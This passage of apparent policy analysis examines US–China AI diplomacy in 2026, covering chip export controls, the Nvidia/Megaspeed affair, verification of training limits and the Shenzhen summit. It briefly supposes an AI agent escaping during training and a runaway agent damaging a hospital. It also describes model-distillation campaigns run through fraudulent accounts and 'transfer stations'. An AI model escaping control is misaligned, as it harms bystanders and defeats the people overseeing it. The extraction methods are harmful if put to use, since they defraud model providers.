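Yet the talks have tended to lack engineers. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, argue that foreign-policy and military specialists dominate the unofficial dialogues on AI and that scientists and companies have too small a part. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have since brought more scientists into the dialogues, and the National Committee's digital economy talks include people from industry. But in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the developer's own security staff would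 have the facts, and none of the main series is designed to introduce them to their counterparts in the other country.

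## Chip controls and model copying as obstacles

While the two governments negotiated over AI incidents, they also disagreed over chips and copied models. Greer had kept export controls out of the New York talks, but the United States continued to tighten them. The latest rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Which chips Chinese companies could get

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia designs the best of them. The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. After the summit, Bessent said the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

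A week earlier, Bessent had described a stricter policy. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) quotes him as saying Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". The H200 is a newer version of the H100 with more memory, so the licensed sales exceeded that limit. He may have misspoken.

Chinese companies had made little use of the licences. Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 but gave no figures. He attributed the shortage of orders to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The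 low demand is surprising if Chinese chips are that scarce.

Renting chips abroad may explain part of the gap. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China, and the older controls on physical exports did not clearly cover this. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

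### The rule of 16 November

On 16 November, before Congress acted, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule on remote access, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone supplying advanced American chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, wherever it is, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

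"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate a chip's score by multiplying the operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several small sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

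The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It formally abolished most of a Biden-era rule that had included controls on model weights, but the Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent's department was therefore tightening chip controls the same week it was preparing to discuss AI safety with China. But the timing probably had more to do with a scandal in Washington than with any plan to pressure Xi. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*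 reported a few days earlier that the measure could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

Two Chinese ministries protested the rule on 17 November. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation. In these reports, neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

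### The Nvidia affair

The scandal concerned Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power on Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement, reported by ABC News, that American officials began investigating it in 2024 for possible breaches of export controls. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected its sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it is also investigating possible false declarations about exported servers.

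Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive, according to Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. He resigned on 12 November and agreed to a closed-door interview with three House committees on 1 December.

The more serious claims were still allegations when Trump and Xi met:

- **Spying:** American intelligence agencies suspected the executive of working for China. Beijing denied it. Trump defended Huang by repeating Huang's own claim to have had "absolutely no idea" that the woman was a spy.
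- **Smuggling:** Megaspeed's accusers say it diverted advanced chips into China. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of this. The alleged offence is different from renting out chips that stay in Malaysia.
- **Interference:** *The New York Times* reported that a Commerce undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, had abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had done so, according to Catalini and Rugaber, in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*.

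The joint statement referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", so even the prosecutors were not yet publicly claiming that a crime had taken place.

American officials said before the summit that Trump did not plan to raise the matter with Xi. Stan reported that Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, expected it to "be in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed". Bessent said afterwards that the spying allegations had not come up.

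The affair mattered to the talks mainly through its effect on American politics. Huang had been perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China, and members of Congress who wanted tighter controls used the scandal to promote three bills, The Business Times reported. One proposal before the Senate would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. If it passed, Trump would find it harder to offer chips in exchange for anything, including cooperation on safety.

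### Treasury against Commerce

Many national security officials wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. Bessent said on television on 13 November that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade representative had favoured this for months, "but Commerce has the pen". He declined to explain the delay and told viewers to ask the Commerce Department.

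Unnamed sources told Axios that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room on the Thursday after the midterm elections, and that Lutnick stammered and promised to look into it. A Commerce spokesperson called the story false and said the two men had no such conversation. Even if the story is false, their disagreement over Megaspeed is evident because Bessent complained in public and the department had not added any company to the list in more than a year.

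Lutnick reportedly wanted to protect trade. According to a *Washington Post* story summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue further limits on chips, and Lutnick objected that they would start a trade war. Trump said he understood both sides and that acting could cause "a blow-up with China". After the summit, Bessent played down his split with Lutnick.

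Beijing therefore had to discuss AI incidents with the cabinet member who was pressing hardest for tighter chip controls. This could have helped the talks politically in Washington, since Bessent is hard to accuse of being soft on China. It also gave Chinese officials a reason to wonder what he would do with technical information about their models.

### The accusations of distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of secretly distilling competitors' models through false accounts, in breach of the terms of use.

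The accusations date back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026).

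The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), issued on 8 September. The agencies accuse those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of running such campaigns. They describe resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide who is asking the questions, and teams of developers who share premium subscriptions. They judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

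The agencies list the American models each company allegedly copied, but publish no account records and do not explain how they traced the requests. Some of their dates are wrong or badly explained. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

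Anthropic has published actual numbers, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
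| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Only Anthropic can see the records behind these figures. It also has an interest in the matter, because it cited distillation when it called for tighter export controls in July (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Still, Google has described similar attempts on its Gemini models, and Chinese developers probably did query American models on a very large scale. The agencies' further claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development is much less certain, because the number of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them.

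China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and in July it had said that many US companies distilled Chinese models. This is a fair defence of the technique, but it does not address the complaint about false accounts. The companies have said less. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not respond to Global Times' request for comment (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

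The dispute could get in the way of safety testing. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to anyone they suspect of distillation. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous abilities also has to send it thousands of questions, and its requests could look like distillation. If the company altered the answers, the testers would get false results without knowing it. An exchange of testing practices might therefore need a list of approved testers whom the companies agree to answer normally.

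Better defences against copying may make the dispute less important. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent.

### Whether to link chips and safety

Neither government publicly made the safety talks conditional on chips or copying. China came closest on 20 October, after Washington had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry demanded an end to the restrictions and, in the same sentence, urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue.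 The ministry may have wanted to discuss the restrictions in the dialogue, although Greer had ruled out discussing chips there, or it may only have meant that they were hurting the atmosphere for talks.

People who want to keep the subjects separate argue that a safety channel has to survive trade disputes, because an accident can happen during one. Bessent made a similar point after the summit, when he said that an understanding with China on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The November rule tested this approach. China protested and threatened countermeasures, but the two leaders still discussed AI two days later. However, the test was mild because China was about to host the summit, and the same officials were still handling both trade and AI.

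McGuire would also keep chips off the dialogue's agenda, but wants Washington to apply "maximum pressure" outside it. McGuire argues that Beijing cares more about catching up than about safety, and won't accept real limits while it thinks it can close its gap of about eight months with the United States. Stricter controls could widen that gap to 18 or 24 months. In McGuire's view, Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep to an agreement because they would expect Washington to catch any cheating.

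This argument has some problems. The United States has been tightening its chip controls since 2022, and by McGuire's own account the Chinese delegation used the 2024 talks to complain about them. McGuire can reply that loopholes kept the pressure too low, which is hard to disprove. But if the United States were two years ahead, it would also have little reason to accept limits on its own models, and the plan relies on it offering some. The argument also concerns agreements that restrict what developers may build, whereas Beijing agreed in September to an incident channel. Chinese companies could still buy the H200 and rent better chips abroad at the time, so Beijing did not need maximum pressure to accept the channel.

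The Chinese side objects that cooperation means little while Washington denies China the technology. In its October statement, the Commerce Ministry treated the restrictions as damaging to cooperation on AI itself. This objection is a reasonable ground for refusing to help American companies make better products, but a poor one for refusing an alert, because a runaway American agent could damage a Chinese hospital regardless of which chips China is allowed to buy.

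The chip rules create a more specific problem for the channel. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes while training on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia. A useful alert would identify the computers it was running on, which could show American officials that the company had broken the new limit. An honest account of why the agent misbehaved might also reveal that the developer had trained it on Claude's answers. The company would then have a strong reason to hide the incident from Beijing, and Beijing to hide it from Washington. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use alerts as evidence in export-control or trade-secret cases, though Chinese officials would have to trust the Treasury and Commerce departments to keep that promise.

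## Arguments over whether a substantive deal was possible

People who argued about the chances of a substantive deal often had different deals in mind. On 23 September, two days before the White House announced the AI Dialogue and the incident channel, a former Trump administration official told Politico that "there isn't a deal to be had on AI" (Goddard 2026, *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*). The announcement did not prove the official wrong, because Politico had been writing about a "grand bargain" and the two governments agreed on much less.

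### Three kinds of deal

At least three results could count as substantive:

- **An agreement to talk** commits the two governments to holding meetings. They had this by September.
- **A working channel** needs named contacts, a notification threshold and someone on duty to answer. In September the governments agreed to establish a channel but published none of these details.
- **A limit on development or release** would restrict what companies in either country may build or deploy. Examples are a cap on the size of training runs, or a ban on publishing the weights of any model that can help make a pathogen. The September texts contain nothing of this kind.

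Some supporters of the talks wanted a limit on AI development. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to explore "pacing the frontier", which means jointly slowing the most advanced development. Others supported talks because they expected them to be less ambitious. Singer, at Carnegie, argued in May for a narrow conversation about extreme risks and called a broad truce in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote that the first talks should aim for a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later.

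Sceptics and optimists sometimes predicted the same outcome. On 21 September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, published forecasts by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis under a headline containing the phrase "little hope". One fellow, Kevin Allison, expected at best "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". Four days later, the governments announced roughly what he had described. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, made a similar forecast in a more optimistic tone, writing that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that the leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

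The sceptics' case rests on five premises, and most of them count mainly against limits:

| Premise | Against an agreement to talk? | Against a working channel? | Against limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries gain more from racing than from restraint | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Nobody can verify promises about software | No | Partly, because nobody can check a government's silence | Yes, except for models released to the public |
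| Beijing uses talks to win time or chips | Yes, if Washington delays its own measures to protect the talks | Hardly | Yes |
| The Trump administration does not want new guardrails | No | Partly, because companies may not report incidents | Yes |
| Crisis lines go unanswered | No | Yes | Indirectly |

### Whether racing pays better than restraint

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the two countries were stuck in "a prisoner's dilemma at two levels" (Kitson, 2026, *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. The two levels are companies and countries, since no laboratory or government can risk slowing down alone.

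The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Each is the value of an outcome to one country:

| | The other country restrains itself | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 4 | 1 |

If the other country restrains itself, racing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the other races, racing brings 1 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining themselves.

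Politicians in both countries talk as if the prize were much larger than 4. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," Trump said on 23 July (Asia Times 2026). In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground" of global competition. The American lead was also shrinking. In early October China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. With a lead that small, Washington has little room to slow down alone, and Beijing has reason to think it will soon catch up.

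Emily Otto, another of the fellows whose forecasts Lewis and colleagues collected, disputes what the winner would get. If AI systems began to improve themselves, Otto argues, either country would end up trying frantically to stop them, so racing alone might be worth only 2. Because mutual restraint is worth 3, a country would then do best to restrain itself if it expected the other to do the same, though it would still race if it expected the other to race. The two governments would only have to reassure each other, which talks can help with, rather than overcome a temptation to cheat.

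Some of the companies in the race partly agree with Otto. A column in Jewish World Review on 10 September noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had just called for voluntary slowdowns until developers shared safety standards. In June Anthropic had said that slower development would probably be good, though it thought a pause would be extremely hard to enforce. But neither government acted in 2026 as if it expected the winner to lose control of its AI, so the premise that the winner would keep control remains a serious objection to limits.

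Competition between the two countries to develop AI is a weak objection to an incident channel, because both can develop AI as fast as they like and still warn each other about accidents. A warning may reveal a weakness, but it does not set the sender's progress back by months.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit

McGuire writes that any agreement restricting China's AI development would be "impossible to verify". American and Soviet negotiators could at least count missile silos on satellite photographs. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files that fits on a few disks, so a developer can hand over or delete one copy and keep another.

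The chips that train a model are easier to find. Suppose the two governments agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in California's SB 53. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would take about 2.9 million days to reach the limit, so finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips. The chips and their cooling would use roughly 40 megawatts of electricity. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it.

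Inspectors who found a data center would still need records to tell whether its chips were training a model, because the same chips can also be used to run models for customers. A developer could save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors could repeat the computation between two copies to see whether they got the same result. If a developer had falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals, inspectors who repeated 100 chosen at random would have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one false interval. They would need access to the developer's model, or secure equipment that could do the checking without revealing the model.

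Whether a 65 percent chance of detection is enough depends on how much a country gains by winning alone. Under the first set of payoffs, a country that secretly races would get 4 if nobody notices, but 1 if the other country catches it and starts racing too. Cheating is therefore worse than honest restraint if the chance of getting caught is above one third. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to be above 78 percent. So the more firmly leaders believe that the winner takes everything, the more reliably inspections need to detect cheating.

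A cap on computing power would also go out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, the developer in the example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after one year and about 3,200 after two. Distillation could reduce the number further. The governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres.

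Some limits would be fairly easy to check, such as a promise not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of danger, because anyone can download a published model and test what it can do. McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, because terrorists could use them against either. The obstacle is political, because the burden would fall mainly on China. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs closed. Beijing would presumably want something in return, and the obvious American equivalent, a limit on what companies do with unreleased models, is among the hardest promises to check.

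McGuire is therefore right about secret development, but "impossible" overstates the difficulty of verifying large training runs and is wrong for public releases. In their study of safety research between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as one of the easier subjects for the two countries to work on together. However, governments can't rely on verification tools until they exist, and nobody could have had a tested inspection system ready for Shenzhen.

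### What each side suspected the other of wanting

McGuire also argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He cites Beijing's behaviour in Geneva and its attitude to arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and claimed that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Chinese leaders to see a limit on AI in the same way.

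He also thinks they lack an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, which changed minds in Washington and Moscow. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until that crisis, and that the hotline and the partial ban on nuclear tests followed within a year. This slightly overstates the case, since both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions there. But fear of war clearly sped up the later agreements.

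The same history is less discouraging for an incident channel. The hotline came first because it was the easiest thing to agree on and required neither government to give up a weapon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they have an AI crisis. McGuire would not wait for a crisis either, but he would use tighter chip controls to make Beijing negotiate seriously. Chinese analysts quoted in CBS News' *Chinese analysts say Trump should "understand pressure doesn't work"* (2026) would expect that plan to fail, because they say pressure alone does not work on Xi.

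The talks could win Beijing time only if they slowed the United States down, and the chip rule of 16 November suggests that they did not. There is still a danger that they will, because Trump was reportedly worried that acting on chip smuggling would cause a "blow-up with China", and officials who value good relations may put off other measures too. The claim that Beijing wanted to win time is the only premise that could count against even an agreement to talk.

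Some former American officials thought talks were worth having even without an agreement, because Washington could learn about China from them. Jeannette Chu called this "self-preservation from a national security standpoint", Chow reported. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States, but Washington has more to gain because American developers disclose more about their failures than Chinese developers do.

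Chinese sceptics make almost the same argument about the United States. Kitson reported that Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution described "a deeply ingrained suspicion" in China that any dialogue on restraint is a trap to slow the country down. In late July Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, predicted that the September talks would produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen Xia expected the United States to concede nothing on technology or export controls, and thought Trump was being friendly because of the midterm elections in early November. According to Asia Times, the columnist told readers that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote.

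This forecast fits the September texts well, since they contain no duty to report and no concession on chips. Washington also announced the new chip rule less than two weeks after the election, though the Nvidia scandal explains the timing better than a plan from July would. But "toothless" is a criticism only if the clauses were meant to restrain somebody, and an emergency channel needs people who answer it more than it needs penalties.

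Chinese scholars were more hopeful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Associated Press that it would be a mistake "to dismiss the entire safety debate as geopolitical competition", because China itself was paying more attention to loss of control, cyberattacks and the safety of AI agents. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, said in the same story that discussions on how to report an emergency could help the two countries "build technical confidence over time" (ABC News, *China and the US are competing for AI dominance*, 21 September 2026). In May, researchers at Fudan University (2026) had called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

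Chinese scholars keep close to official policy, so their optimism is good evidence that Beijing wanted the talks to continue, but weak evidence of what it would concede. Samm Sacks, an American at Johns Hopkins University, gave more independent support, telling the Associated Press that the Chinese side had shown real interest in discussing how to share information on AI and cyber incidents with American experts.

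George Chen of The Asia Group expected the United States and China to cooperate on a few subjects of common interest. He told Lim and Kok that China saw a "zero sum" mindset in Washington as the main problem, because the United States hoped to widen its lead. He thought harder subjects, such as AI weapons and distillation, could come up at later meetings.

### Whether Washington wanted guardrails

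The Trump administration did not want limits on AI at home, so it was unlikely to accept them from China. In mid-September Trump wrote that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same week that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) contrasts Washington's opposition to new rules with China's strict laws on AI content and data.

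A government can end a race among its own companies by passing a law that binds all of them, so Mehta's dilemma persists at the company level only while the government declines to regulate. China has the legal power to pass such a law, but its rules focus more on political content than on extreme risks. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year, according to Jewish World Review. Allison thought the two governments meant different things by "risk", because Beijing's overriding concern was protecting the Communist Party.

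But members of the same administration promoted the talks. Bessent told reporters in September that "it behooves all of us to put up guardrails". ABC News reported that even Kratsios, who had ruled out global governance of AI, said on television that a conversation with China about avoiding shared risks could be "fruitful". These statements are consistent with Trump's if by guardrails Bessent meant protections against criminals and accidents, which would not slow American companies down.

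R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* defends this position in detail. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, supports crisis channels with China because they would not constrain American AI development. It opposes enforceable limits and warns that talks can gradually move towards such limits, as earlier talks did before the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

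The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it, which shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody can check. The naval treaty limited battleships, which were easy to count. That limit held for a decade, but it ended after Japan, which wanted more ships, openly gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. R Street's concern about drift towards limits has some basis, since Washington and Moscow signed the test ban less than two months after the hotline agreement. But each agreement needed its own signature, and the Senate had to approve the test ban, so a hotline would not commit Washington to a limit by accident.

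The administration's dislike of rules could still weaken the channel, because without a federal duty to report incidents, the US government can pass on only what companies choose to tell it.

### Whether anyone would answer

The sceptics' best argument that a channel would not work is the record of earlier hotlines, especially the calls that Chinese leaders did not take. Lim and Kok found it unclear how the proposed alert system would do better. Elly Rostoum, another fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thought neither country had much interest in cooperating on cybersecurity. She said that any force their mid-2010s agreement not to hack each other once had was "pretty much gone".

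The usual reply is that the older lines had the wrong design. Karson and Koh say a dedicated AI channel would improve on them in speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. That answers part of the objection, because technical staff could take a call about a runaway agent that a defence minister would not. But no design can make leaders talk when they have decided not to, and Chinese duty officers would still need permission to say anything useful.

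Regular meetings might help more than better equipment. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the May summit published by Stanford University, doubted that routine negotiations would build trust between the two governments, but thought they could stop either one from wrecking the truce on a whim. Godek and Elmgren likewise base their optimism on the two militaries' long-running maritime talks. A veteran American diplomat recalls in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues, but still recommends talking as the first step.

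Practice messages could settle this objection in a way that more argument cannot. If even those went unanswered for days, the sceptics would have been right about the channel, whatever the leaders had signed. An unanswered line would also weaken any future limit, because a government that suspected a breach would have nobody to ask about it.

### Predictions for Shenzhen

Most of the dated forecasts above were about the September meeting in Washington, and they became less useful once the governments had announced a dialogue and a channel. By October the open question was whether the Shenzhen meeting would add anything to these.

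Matt Sheehan and Kyle Chan were the most clearly hopeful about a substantive deal. At Brookings on 6 October, they named two results they would like to see, and Chan called both feasible. The sceptics who spoke closer to the summit were mostly discussing the US–China relationship as a whole. The Business Times reported on 15 November that Ryan Hass of Brookings thought the Chinese wanted to "prolong this fragile stability for as long as they can".

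David Sacks, an Asia specialist who shares his name with Trump's former AI adviser, emphasised the summit's symbolism at a briefing on 18 November, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026). Xi was expected to seek a fourth term as party leader at a congress in 2027, and Sacks thought the summit would help him present China as a peer of the United States. Stan reported the same day that American officials had told CNBC the talks would concentrate on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

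| Date | Who | Expectation for Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Sheehan and Chan, in China Daily | A structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents |
| 6 October | James Andrew Lewis, in China Daily | No specific forecast, but standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic than arms control |
| 23 October | Unnamed sources, in The Star | Cooperation on AI as a "potential deliverable" |
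| 10 November | Bessent, in EconoTimes | Progress on the dialogue, including how to assess models before release and keep humans in control |
| 15 November | Observers, in The Business Times | No big changes |
| 18 November | American officials, in Stan | A focus on the existing trade agreement |
| 18 November | A risk analyst, in Stan | Room for an AI security hotline |
| 18 November | Sacks, at the Council on Foreign Relations | A symbolic success for Xi |

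Nobody in the table predicted a limit on what either country could build. Hass and Sacks both describe a Chinese leader who valued a calm, successful meeting. Xi therefore had reason to agree to something on AI that required few concessions, but also to avoid a difficult negotiation over notification thresholds in the same week.

Several of these expectations would be hard to prove wrong. "No big changes" could be true whether or not the governments finished the channel, and almost any friendly sentence about AI would count as progress on the dialogue. Sheehan and Chan set a better test, because an observer could check whether the dialogue had a schedule and the channel had people to run it. The safest forecast came from Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura, who thought in September that loosening chip export controls was not open to negotiation. Disputes over the controls were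 still unresolved when the leaders parted in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

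## What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced no incident framework. By 6 December neither government appeared to have published a text on AI incidents, reported a November session of the AI Dialogue or declared the incident channel open. The most specific result concerned military decisions, which the reported framework had not covered. The public knows of this result mainly from a television interview with Bessent.

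### The Chinese account

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It follows a passage on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud and precedes one on Taiwan. The readout does not mention the AI Dialogue, the incident channel or military uses of AI.

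The readout also presents the sentence as Xi's own view and records no reply from Trump on AI. In September, by contrast, the Chinese Foreign Ministry had listed the dialogue and the channel among the points on which both sides agreed. The only new agreement in the readout is to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for the relationship as a whole.

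This does not mean that Beijing had gone back on the September agreement. Xi also told Trump that the relationship now depended on concrete action to carry out what they had already agreed, which would include the points on AI. His wording was slightly broader than in Washington, where he had spoken of preventing misuse and abuse, because "safety risks" also covers a model that goes wrong without anyone misusing it. But China was the host and wanted a successful summit, so it would very probably have publicised a finished framework. The absence of one from its readout is good evidence that officials had not finished it.

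### Trump's "minimum guardrails"

The White House does not appear to have issued a readout or fact sheet on the meeting, although it had published one on the last night of Xi's September visit. On 19 November it published *ICYMI* (2026), a release promoting an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen, with "Super Intelligence" among the subjects in its title. Fox broadcast the interview live on the evening of the 18th in the United States, the morning of the 19th in China, so Trump probably gave it before his meeting with Xi.

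Trump did not formally take questions from reporters while he was in China, although presidents usually do on foreign trips (Ordoñez, 2026, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*). His account of the conversation about AI comes from an interview with NBC News after the day's meetings.

That interview led to reports that the two leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails. For example, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to "establish" such guardrails. Trump claimed less. According to *Trump* (2026), the Danish newspaper B.T.'s version of the Reuters report on the interview, he said that he and Xi considered guardrails positive, at least at a minimal level. When NBC asked what a minimal level meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'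 from unprecedented summit* (2026) likewise says the two leaders agreed only that guardrails were good.

Agreeing that guardrails are good does not commit either leader to building any. On the flight home from Beijing in May, Trump had said something very similar to his NBC remark. On the morning of his September talks with Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The NBC remark is more positive than the September post, but it goes no further than what he said in May.

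On the day he met Xi, Trump also spoke against regulating AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation and contrasts it with Xi's appeal for human control. According to BigGo Finance, he said he opposed strong rules meant to control and suppress the technology and would not allow them. Any minimal guardrail he had in mind was unlikely to restrict what American companies may build.

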